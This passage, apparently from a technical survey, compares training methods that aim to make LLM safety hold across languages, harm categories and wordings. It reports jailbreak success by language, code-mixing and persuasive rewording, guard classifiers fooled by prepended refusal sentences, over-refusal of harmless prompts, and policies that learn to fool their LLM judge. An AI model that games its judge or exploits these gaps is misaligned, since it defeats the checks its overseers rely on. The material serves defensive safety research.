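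Group DRO gives more weight to languages with higher loss, but a higher loss may not mean less safe behavior. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a safe answer. This loss can be high in Swahili because the model writes poor Swahili, even if it would refuse. Group DRO would then put weight on Swahili to improve its grammar, and put less on a language that the model writes fluently but less safely. The number of tokens per word also differs between languages, which makes the losses harder to compare.

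DPO avoids part of this problem because it measures change from the starting model, but every pair then starts with a loss of log 2, whether the model refuses 90% of harmful prompts in that language or 4%. Group DRO therefore gives the less safe language no extra weight at first. The weights separate only when the model learns some languages more slowly than others, and slow learning is an imperfect sign that the model is less safe in a language. A developer could instead set the weights from refusal rates measured on held-out validation prompts, counting harmful and harmless prompts separately.

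Translated datasets also contain the same number of prompts in every language, so any advantage of adaptive weights has to come from differences in difficulty.

### The borders between languages

Labeling examples by language costs little, but obtaining examples in each language can be expensive. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating answers for their four training languages at $650 for fine-tuning and $1,200 for methods that need preference pairs. These costs encourage developers to merge languages into resource tiers, but researchers disagree on which languages belong in each tier. Aziz and colleagues classify Polish as high-resource, while Krasnodębska and colleagues, who studied only European languages, classify it as low-resource.

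A language's share of the web is also a poor guide to what a particular model has learned. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how often six models preferred a reply that agreed with the user over one that disagreed or refused. Most models did so more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose developers had targeted some of those low-resource languages, the difference was at most 1 point. But in five languages that were almost absent from the usual training data, Sarvam-M's rate was 36.4 points higher than in the high-resource tier. Sycophancy is a different fault from answering harmful requests, but these results suggest that developers should form tiers from their own model's results.

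A test also can't reveal gaps in languages it leaves out. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages, from Arabic to Turkish, but none of the six that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource. Anthropic found small differences between seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show how the model behaves in other languages. The large gaps in refusal described above come from small or older models, and they may be narrower in the strongest current ones.

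Two languages can have similar refusal rates but different attack success rates. In the tests by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of harmful prompts in English and 36% in Nigerian Pidgin, but its attack success rate was 16% in English and 31% in Pidgin. A developer might put the two languages in one group because they are close and have similar refusal rates. If that group contained mainly English, its combined results would hide most of the difference in attack success.

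Speakers also switch between languages within a sentence. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes mixed-language prompts as a separate pattern of failure from requests translated into a low-resource language. Lemofouet and colleagues cite tests on two much older models, in which mixed prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time.

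Group DRO offers no guarantee for prompts that mix languages, because no group contains them. Its uncertainty set includes a test in which half the prompts are in English and half in Yoruba, but not one in which every prompt is half English and half Yoruba. A developer could add a group for each pair of languages, but 23 languages make 253 pairs, most of which would have very few examples. One group for all mixed prompts is more practical, though it would average over very different combinations of languages.

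Even within one language, the wording and subject of a request matter. Aziz and colleagues also tested their three models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, some of which concern local matters such as separatism and religious tension. Before the repair, the models refused only 6.0%, 14.9% and 16.2% of them, well below most of their rates on translated prompts in the low-resource tier. The two sets differ in both language and content, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the lower rates. But the classifiers did worst on information hazards, such as privacy leaks and misleading claims, and better on direct requests for help with wrongdoing, and grouping prompts by language does not capture this difference.

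## Harm categories as groups: a separate safety margin for each category

Many safety datasets label each prompt with a type of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or hate speech, so developers can often group prompts by category without extra labeling. Grouping this way can reveal failures that grouping by language hides, such as Claude Mythos Preview's failures on requests about illegal substances. But harm categories are harder to define than languages, because developers set the boundaries themselves and people disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

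### How far refusal varies by category

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured failures by category in three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They started from versions without built-in safety behaviour, so all refusals had to come from the new training. GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into categories and judged the answers. The table gives, as percentages, each category's share of the training prompts and its attack success rate on new prompts, pooled over the three models.

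| | Share of training prompts | Rate after ordinary DPO | Rate after easy-to-hard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Other, not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
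| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After ordinary DPO, the categories with less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined failure rate of 29.7%, against 16.5% for the others. A shortage of training data explains only part of the variation. Illegal activity made up a quarter of the training data and still had a failure rate of 21.6%, while child sexual abuse had almost no training data and no failures. Sampling every category equally often would therefore not be enough to equalise the rates.

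The last column shows the researchers' method, which uses no category labels. It orders the preference pairs by whether the starting model's answer is closer to the safe answer or the unsafe one, and trains on the easier pairs first. This improved every category that had any failures. As with self-distillation across languages, a better training procedure helped the worst groups without group weights. The wide gaps also depend on the starting model. When Kumar and colleagues applied DPO to the normal releases of the same models, the attack success rate was at most 6.7% on each of their three test sets.

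Developers of commercial models also publish scores by category. OpenAI reports the percentage of answers that do not break its content policy, shown here for two of its 2026 models.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3 | 95.9 |
| Self-harm | 84.4 | 93.4 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 91.4 |
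| Extremism | 92.5 | 90.6 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 76.5 |

These scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Prompts may also be harder in some categories than in others, so a low score for gore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is weakest there. Failures also differ in severity. A graphic description usually does less harm than assistance with a violent attack, but a worst-group objective ignores this difference unless the developer weights each category's loss by severity. Some datasets already include severity labels. PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), for example, has labels for three levels of severity and 19 categories of harm.

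A large gap between categories can close quickly once a developer measures it. In tests OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 scored 27.3% on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance, but between 65% and 94% on eleven other categories. The October version scored 92.6% on mental health and 97.6% on emotional reliance.

### How the answer depends on the taxonomy

The worst category's failure rate depends on how finely a developer divides the data. Suppose 400 prompts about self-harm have an attack success rate of 1% and 100 prompts about disordered eating have a rate of 11%. Combined into one category, the prompts have a rate of 3%, but if they are kept separate, the highest rate is 11%. The rate of a merged category is a weighted mean of the rates of its parts, so merging categories can never raise the highest rate.

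According to *Section 8*, before Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged child grooming with the sexualisation of children. The gap between a model's best and worst categories is therefore comparable only between models tested with the same categories.

Some requests belong to several categories. A request for a plan for a fake online pharmacy involves fraud, drugs and physical harm, but group DRO requires each example to be in exactly one group. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes a way to avoid choosing a single category. For each category, the method averages a model's activations separately over safe and unsafe examples. It then measures how much closer a new activation is to the unsafe average than to the safe one, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The pharmacy request could score highly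 in all three categories. The method uses these scores to steer a model while it answers, but a developer could also use them in training to divide an example's loss among several groups.

### A margin that follows each category's failures

Instead of weighting the groups, a developer can demand a larger preference for the safe answer in the categories that need it. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDPO*, add such a demand to DPO, but use the same one for every category. As *BSO* (2026) explains, they first swap the answers in any pair whose preferred answer is unsafe and whose rejected answer is safe. They then add a margin Δ to every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. With h again standing for the model's shift towards the preferred answer, the loss for such a pair is

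−log σ(β · h − Δ).

The table shows how the margin affects the loss and its slope for a pair whose β · h has already reached 2. The slope sets how strongly the pair still changes the model.

| Margin Δ | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Without a margin, training has nearly finished with this pair. With a margin of 3, the pair has about six times as much influence.

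In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that treating every preference pair alike produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. They set a separate constraint for each category, with its own margin. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model improves there.

A textbook rule for enforcing constraints shows how such a margin can move. It is a sketch of the idea and not Cat-DPO's own formula. Let u_g be the current share of unsafe answers in category g, τ the highest share that the developer accepts, and η a step size. After each round of training, the new margin is

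Δ_g ← max(0, Δ_g + η · (u_g − τ)).

Suppose the margins for drugs and hate speech both start at 1, τ is 5% and η is 2. If 25% of the answers about drugs are unsafe, the margin for drugs rises to 1.4. If 2% of the answers to hateful requests are unsafe, the margin for hate speech falls to 0.94. Each margin keeps moving in the same direction as long as its category's rate of unsafe answers stays on the same side of the 5% limit.

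Cat-DPO's margins respond to unsafe answers, whereas group DRO responds to DPO losses, which start out equal in every group. Once the model reaches an acceptable level, a constraint stops adding pressure, while a worst-group objective like group DRO continues to favour the group with the highest loss, even if all the losses are low. A developer could go further and set a constraint for every prompt.

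Yang and colleagues tested Cat-DPO with two base models against six other preference-learning methods. Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness, reduced the variance in safety between categories, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst category. The better average makes it less likely that the gap narrowed because the best category declined. These results are the most direct evidence that using harm categories in training helps the weak categories.

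### Balanced data and a reward model for each category

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, tried to correct the imbalance in the data itself. They cite SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, for the observation that existing datasets contain too many prompts about fraud and stereotypes and only about a third as many about self-harm. They did not measure this imbalance themselves and do not explain it. One plausible reason is that fraud takes many forms, so examples are easy to write or collect. The pattern also varies between datasets. For example, fraud made up only 2.5% of Kumar and colleagues' training prompts.

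Their method, DR-IRL, has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo writes refusals with brief reasoning for harmful prompts in seven categories, with 10,000 examples in each. The categories are insults, discrimination, crime, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics.
2. For each category, the researchers train a separate reward model to score these refusals above the language model's own answers. Inferring a reward from demonstrations in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.
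3. The language model writes several answers to each prompt. The reward model for that category scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.
4. A difficulty factor scales the size of each update.

The difficulty factor is the product of two ratios. The first is σ(δ)/σ(δ̄), where δ measures how much the model's answer differs from the reference refusal and δ̄ is the mean of δ in the same category. Because this ratio compares each prompt with its own category, it shifts weight between prompts within a category but hardly between categories. The second ratio compares a category's mean reward gap with and without outliers, so it should usually be close to one. DR-IRL therefore gives the seven categories roughly equal weight, even if the model fails far more often in one of them. This resembles the equal sampling that Sagawa and colleagues tested, which nearly matched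 group DRO on images but failed on sentence pairs.

Cheng and colleagues report that DR-IRL had higher refusal rates than four alternatives in all seven categories. They also ran StrongReject with two kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). DR-IRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.42 to 0.94, where 1 is best, while the strongest alternative reached 0.88. For Qwen-2-7B, DR-IRL raised the score from 0.39 to 0.88, while the strongest alternative reached 0.85.

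It is unclear how much of this comes from the categories. Removing the difficulty factors lowered the StrongReject score for Llama by about 8 points, but the researchers did not compare their method with a single reward model trained on the same examples, or with the same method on unbalanced data. The separate reward models ranked the reference refusals above the model's replies 91.1% of the time, better than two general reward models in every category. But these reward models were trained on the same kind of refusals, so the comparison does not show how much it helps to have one for each category.

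### Why harmless prompts need groups of their own

If every group contains only harmful prompts, worst-group training can favor a model that refuses everything. That model might have a loss of 0.05 in every category, while a more selective model has a loss of 0.05 in most categories and 0.15 on drugs. The model that refuses everything then has the lower worst-group loss. Adding a group of harmless questions about drugs, such as which painkillers are safe to take together, can reverse the ranking. If the model that refuses everything has a loss of 3.0 on this group and the selective model has a loss of 0.2, the selective model has the lower worst-group loss.

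A single group for all harmless prompts would give much weaker protection against over-refusal. If 95% of them were everyday requests and 5% were close to the border with harm, a model could refuse every borderline prompt and still answer 95% of the group. The borderline prompts therefore need their own groups, ideally one for each harmful category, since over-refusal can appear in a single area. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more often.

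The danger of refusing harmless questions is greatest when the safe answers in the training data are all refusals, as they are in DR-IRL. Cheng and colleagues tested its helpfulness on school mathematics and factual questions, among other tasks, but these reveal little about how it handles harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO's near-perfect safety as coming "at the cost of conservativeness". A public listing of Yang and colleagues' results gives Cat-DPO a compliance score of 77.5 on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with harmful prompts included for contrast. If this score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, it declined more than one in five of them.

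However, safety training does not always cause over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues trained only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. The models they started with had lost their built-in refusals, which probably helped. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses unnecessarily less often.

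Developers can build the same protection into the reward. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that scores every answer for safety, utility and honesty but combines the scores differently for harmful and harmless prompts. The reward gives priority to safety when the prompt is harmful. For harmless prompts it uses a minimum, so a high safety score can't make up for low utility. The method also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, but only on harmless prompts.

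### Categories with disputed labels

Borderline prompts protect against over-refusal, but people also disagree about them most often. In Kumar and colleagues' results, the category "other, not clearly harmful" had the highest attack success rate under both training methods. Political campaigning and unqualified professional advice were next. Many people would want a model to draft a campaign speech or explain a contract, so other developers may accept some of the answers counted here as successful attacks.

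Disagreement puts a floor under the loss. Suppose that annotators prefer a refusal for a share p of the prompts in a category and a full answer for the rest, and that nothing in the prompts predicts which they will choose. The best a model can do is to match that share, which leaves an average DPO loss of

−p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p).

The floor is 0.33 if 10% of the labels go against the majority, 0.61 if 30% do and 0.69 if the annotators split evenly. A large network can get below the floor on its training data by memorising individual labels, but not on new examples.

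In group DRO, the category whose lowest achievable loss is highest can take most of the weight. If the loss on political campaigning can't fall below 0.61, the loss on fraud can rise from 0.05 to 0.60 without changing the maximum. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) warns that one very noisy group can dominate training in this way at the expense of the others. Constraints have a similar problem. If a category can't meet the developer's limit because annotators disagree about what counts as unsafe, a rule like the one sketched above raises that category's margin after every round.

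### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose measuring each group against the best result that is possible for it. Write L*_g for the lowest loss that any setting of the model's parameters can achieve on group g. Their objective is

minimise over θ: max_g [L_g(θ) − L*_g].

The difference in brackets is called the excess loss, or regret. It leaves out the part of the loss that training cannot eliminate. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two models on fraud, where annotators agree, and political campaigning, where they don't.

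| | Fraud | Political campaigning | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable loss | 0.05 | 0.60 | |
| Loss of model A | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss of model B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Excess loss of model A | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Excess loss of model B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The ordinary worst-group objective chooses B, which is slightly better on campaigning and far worse on fraud. The excess-loss objective chooses A.

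Agarwal and Zhang use an even simpler example to prove that this can happen. One group always produces the number 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, must estimate both means under squared loss. Under the worst-group objective, 0.6 is better because its highest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.6 is a poor estimate for the first group, where its excess loss over the better of the two estimates is 0.21. The highest excess loss for 0.3 is only 0.03, in the second group.

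A second example from the same paper shows that the excess-loss objective can also lead to a bad choice. The table sets a small quantity in the example to 0.01.

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The excess-loss objective selects model 2, even though model 3 is almost as good on group 1 and much better on group 2. This happens because the objective measures loss on group 1 relative to model 1, which does far better on that group than the other models but is useless on group 2.

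Safety training could produce the same situation. Excess loss on harmless prompts is measured against a model that answers everything, and excess loss on harmful prompts against one that refuses everything. A single model can nearly match both where the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. It may be unable to do so on borderline prompts, and small differences in excess loss could then determine how much harm the chosen model allows.

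The best achievable losses are also unknown at the start. Zhang and colleagues' simplest method is to train a separate model on each group, record its loss on fresh examples, and subtract that loss during group DRO. They also give a version that updates the separate models and the shared one together, so it can return a usable result at any time. In both versions, the error bound grows only slowly with the number of groups if each round draws an example from every group. The proof assumes convex losses. With 19 harm categories, the method would need 19 extra training runs. A category with few examples would also get a poor estimate, because the model trained on it would generalise badly and make the category look harder than it is.

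Subtracting the best achievable loss is the wrong remedy if that loss comes from faulty labels. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, because "preferred" there means only the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, since annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. Removing the faulty pairs left 10,931 of 92,840. Subtraction would have kept them in the training data, where they could still teach the model to prefer unsafe answers.

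## Phrasings as groups: one request in different words

A developer can list every language in a dataset and every harm category, but not every way to word a request. Someone who wants help with fraud can ask bluntly, in slang or as part of a story, and a model that refuses one version may answer another. To group prompts by wording, a developer has to apply the same transformations, such as turning a request into a question or using technical terms, to each request in a set. Each transformation then defines a group, which contains one version of every request.

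Groups made by applying different transformations to the same requests are easy to label, because the developer knows which transformation produced each prompt. Because the underlying requests are the same, a performance gap between groups cannot come from subject matter, as it can with harm categories. But a worst-group objective protects only against mixtures of the chosen transformations, and some transformations change a request's meaning as well as its wording.

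### Refusal by style of wording

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways and tested eight models on them. The table shows four of those models, with the attack success rate on the original instructions (per cent) and the change after rewriting (percentage points).

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 30 | 35 | 18 | 67 |
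| Question | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 | −4 | −11 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
| Role play | +5 | +8 | 0 | +30 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | +52 to +65 | +27 to +45 | +49 to +67 | +5 to +22 |
| Encoded text (four codes) | −30 to +16 | −35 to −32 | −18 | −67 to −65 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are weak evidence about current ones, but the differences between styles are more informative. Technical terms and persuasion made all four models less safe, while slang made two less safe and two safer. A developer who used another model's list of dangerous styles would put some of the weight on the wrong styles.

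Xie and colleagues counted nonsense as refusal, so the low attack success rates on encoded text mostly reflect poor comprehension, as with Qwen3-32B in Yoruba. GPT-4o could apparently read two of the codes, and its attack success rate on them rose by 12 and 16 points. A style that looks safe in one model can therefore become a weakness in a more capable successor.

### Failures that no single style reveals

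Newer models show a different pattern. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded in the original English, in the form with the highest success rate, and in at least one form.

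| | Original | Worst single form | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 (Chinese) | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 (paraphrase) | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 (three forms tied) | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 (original) | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 (Chinese) | 25.1 |

No form was the worst for every model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original wording had the highest attack success rate, so group DRO over the five forms would probably put most of its weight on that wording. Yet almost half of the requests that succeeded in at least one form failed in the original wording.

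The reason is that different requests succeed in different forms. Let L(z, c) be the loss on request z after transformation c. Then

max_c [mean over z of L(z, c)] ≤ mean over z of [max_c L(z, c)].

The left side is the worst-group objective with styles as groups. The right side finds the worst wording of each request separately and then averages over requests. Suppose ten requests are each written in five styles, and a model fails each request in only one style, with two failures per style. Every style then has a failure rate of 20%, but every request has one wording that fails and four that work. To close these gaps, a developer has to compare wordings of the same request, which requires including several of them in each training step.

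Chance does not explain the extra failures. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness in the answers set to a minimum, and no request that had been safe became unsafe. Changes in meaning also explain little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only rewrites that kept the original intent lowered the last figure from 27.8% to 25.9%. However, the sample of wordings is narrow because three of the four transformations used the same Chinese translation software.

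Rewriting also made models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same transformations to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, and models answered between 6% and 18% of them in the original wording but refused them in at least one other. For DeepSeek-V3, this was three times the share of harmful requests whose responses changed from safe to unsafe.

### Average loss, worst wording and a penalty on differences

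Because the versions of a request share one intent, a developer can also train the model to treat them alike. One way is to add an invariance penalty to the training objective, which grows with the differences in loss between wordings. The table applies three criteria to one harmful request in four wordings, using invented losses for three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
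| Plain | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Question | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Role play | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Technical terms | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Worst-wording loss | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.164 | 0.009 | 0 |

A does best under the average objective but fails on technical terms, while B does best under the worst-wording objective. C has the lowest variance because it is equally bad on all four wordings.

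Developers would normally add the variance to the average loss instead of using it alone:

average loss + λ × variance.

The combined objective is then lowest for A when λ, the strength of the penalty, is below about 0.65, for B when λ is between 0.65 and about 57, and for C above that. A moderate penalty can therefore work well, but a developer has to find the right strength. The worst-wording objective avoids this problem because making the model worse on a good wording can never lower the highest loss. But it does not protect the good wordings, since their losses can rise as far as the maximum without increasing the objective.

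In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found a real case of consistency achieved in the wrong way. They studied guard models, classifiers that check whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. One model gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 but gave another refusal with much the same meaning a score of 0.41. They trained six guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score.

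Using the mean score of the paraphrases as the target made the verdicts much more consistent, but partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from its starting level by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. A more cautious target used a score near the bottom quarter when a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest, so that those few could not pull the others up. This raised accuracy by 2.8% and 2.4% respectively, though for many answers it made the verdicts less consistent than the mean did.

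### Wordings with reliable and unreliable feedback

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that safety training faces a further difficulty, because some wordings come with better feedback than others. Their aim is context-invariant alignment, in which a model's behaviour depends on the intent of a request and not on its form. For each request they build two kinds of prompt:

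- Anchor prompts restrict the answer to a format such as multiple choice, so a program can check it against a known solution.
- Open prompts allow a free answer. In the safety data they use common jailbreak templates, and another language model has to judge the answers.

The judge makes mistakes, and the model in training can learn to write unsafe answers that the judge rates highly. The model's measured loss is therefore less reliable on open prompts than on anchors.

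An ordinary invariance penalty ignores this difference. With L_a for the anchor loss and L_o for the open loss, it gives the objective

½ (L_a + L_o) + (λ/4) · (L_a − L_o)².

Suppose λ is 2, the anchor loss is 0.10 and the open loss is 0.90. The objective equals 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82. If the anchor loss rises to 0.30 and the open loss stays the same, the objective falls to 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78. Training can thus lower the objective by damaging the one behaviour that the developer can check. Wang and colleagues prove that update directions with this effect generally exist whenever λ exceeds 1/(L_o − L_a), which is 1.25 here.

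Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), changes the penalty to

λ · (L_o − [L_a])²,

where the square brackets mean that training treats the anchor loss as a constant when it works out how to change the parameters. The penalty then acts only on the open prompts and offers no direct reward for making the anchors worse. The anchor loss can still change, because both kinds of prompt share the same parameters.

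If the model does worse on open prompts than on anchors, the penalty strengthens the training signal for good open answers. If the model appears to do better on open prompts, the penalty lowers their reward, on the assumption that the model is fooling the judge. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, since a model may really be better at writing a safe answer than at answering a multiple-choice question.

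Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The base method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the prompt's average. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored the open-ended answers in the final tests. The table gives the safety results in per cent, where "All versions" is the share of requests for which the model handled every version correctly. The new wordings came from different models and procedures than the training prompts.

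| | Familiar wordings, single prompts | Familiar wordings, all versions | New wordings, single prompts | New wordings, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 96.9 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| With ordinary penalty | 82.2 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 8.8 |
| With AIR | 98.5 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 60.8 |

The base method handled 97% of familiar prompts correctly but failed on at least one version of more than a quarter of the requests. On new wordings, it failed on at least one version of 86% of the requests. AIR helped most on new wordings, and it also helped when the researchers used a different base method. Averaged over all three subjects, AIR raised the share of requests with every version correct by 12.71 points on familiar wordings and 33.49 points on new ones.

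The ordinary penalty did worse than no penalty. It lowered the "all versions" score on familiar wordings by 36 points in safety, but by only about 4 in mathematics, where a program can check most answers. This fits the idea that unreliable feedback causes the damage, although the two subjects also differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether AIR works better than a worst-group objective. Group DRO would give more weight to the open prompts if the judge scored them low, but it would reduce that weight if the model learned to fool the judge, and it would have no anchor to reveal the deception. The safety data came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the safety scores do not measure over-refusal.

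A related method uses the model's own answer to the plain wording as the training target. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used self-distillation, as Qin and colleagues did across languages. A frozen copy of the model received plain harmful requests, and the model learned to match the copy's probabilities while answering the same requests in jailbreak wordings. With 100 training requests, the models resisted nearly 99% of attacks on new requests, even when the researchers trained an attacker against each model.

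This works only if the frozen copy answers the plain wording safely. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models answered some plain requests harmfully, and on those requests a frozen copy would teach the wrong behaviour.

### Classifiers that mistake refusal phrases for safety

Wang and colleagues also tested an extremely poor judge, a program that gave full marks to any open answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The base method soon earned nearly perfect marks without becoming safe, while AIR recovered much of the safe behaviour because the anchors still had proper feedback. Real classifiers can have a milder form of the same fault.

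Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced it to the training data of guard models. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In the GR-Train dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, even though an answer can contain both an apology and harmful instructions.

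To test this, the researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They did the same with sentences that expressed no refusal. The table gives the percentage of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
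| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The last two models barely reacted to refusal phrases in particular. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe answers that respond to harmful prompts in varied ways, such as explaining the danger or offering other help. These answers may have weakened the link between refusal phrases and safety, though the models also differ in ways other than their data. Four other guard models with undisclosed training data also had the fault to varying degrees.

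Feng and colleagues did not try worst-group training. They cite Sagawa and colleagues only on misleading associations in data, but their problem has the same structure as waterbirds on land. The natural partition has four groups, one for each combination of harmful or unharmful content with the presence or absence of a refusal phrase. The most important group is harmful content with a refusal phrase. WildGuardMix has no such examples among its answers to harmful prompts, so group DRO would have nothing to upweight there. GR-Train has 114, about 0.3% of its answers to harmful prompts. A developer could create more by adding refusal sentences to harmful answers, as Feng and colleagues did for their test.

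Their own repair does not change the training data. They used 300 examples in which an added refusal had changed the verdict to find the internal components that produced the wrong verdicts, then switched those components off. Across seven guard models, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked when the refusal sentence was in the middle or at the end of an answer, and the models judged unaltered answers about as well as before.

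A fault like this in the judge could misdirect the group weights in worst-group training. If some wordings elicit answers that apologise and then comply, the judge may score those answers as safe. The measured loss on these wordings would then be low, and group DRO would give them less weight.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Language models can make the opposite mistake with prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", meaning to stop a program. The request is harmless, but its words resemble those of a violent one.

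*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tests how much a single word affects refusals. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one suspect word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unrelated word changed it by at most 2. The wording alone caused some of the refusals, but many remained after the change.

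A developer could turn this into four groups by splitting both harmful and harmless prompts by whether they contain an alarming word. This would give borderline harmless prompts their own group, but it is hard to know which words to list. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models also learn to react to the innocent parts of harmful training prompts, such as ordinary events or a plea for help. A list of alarming words would leave these out.

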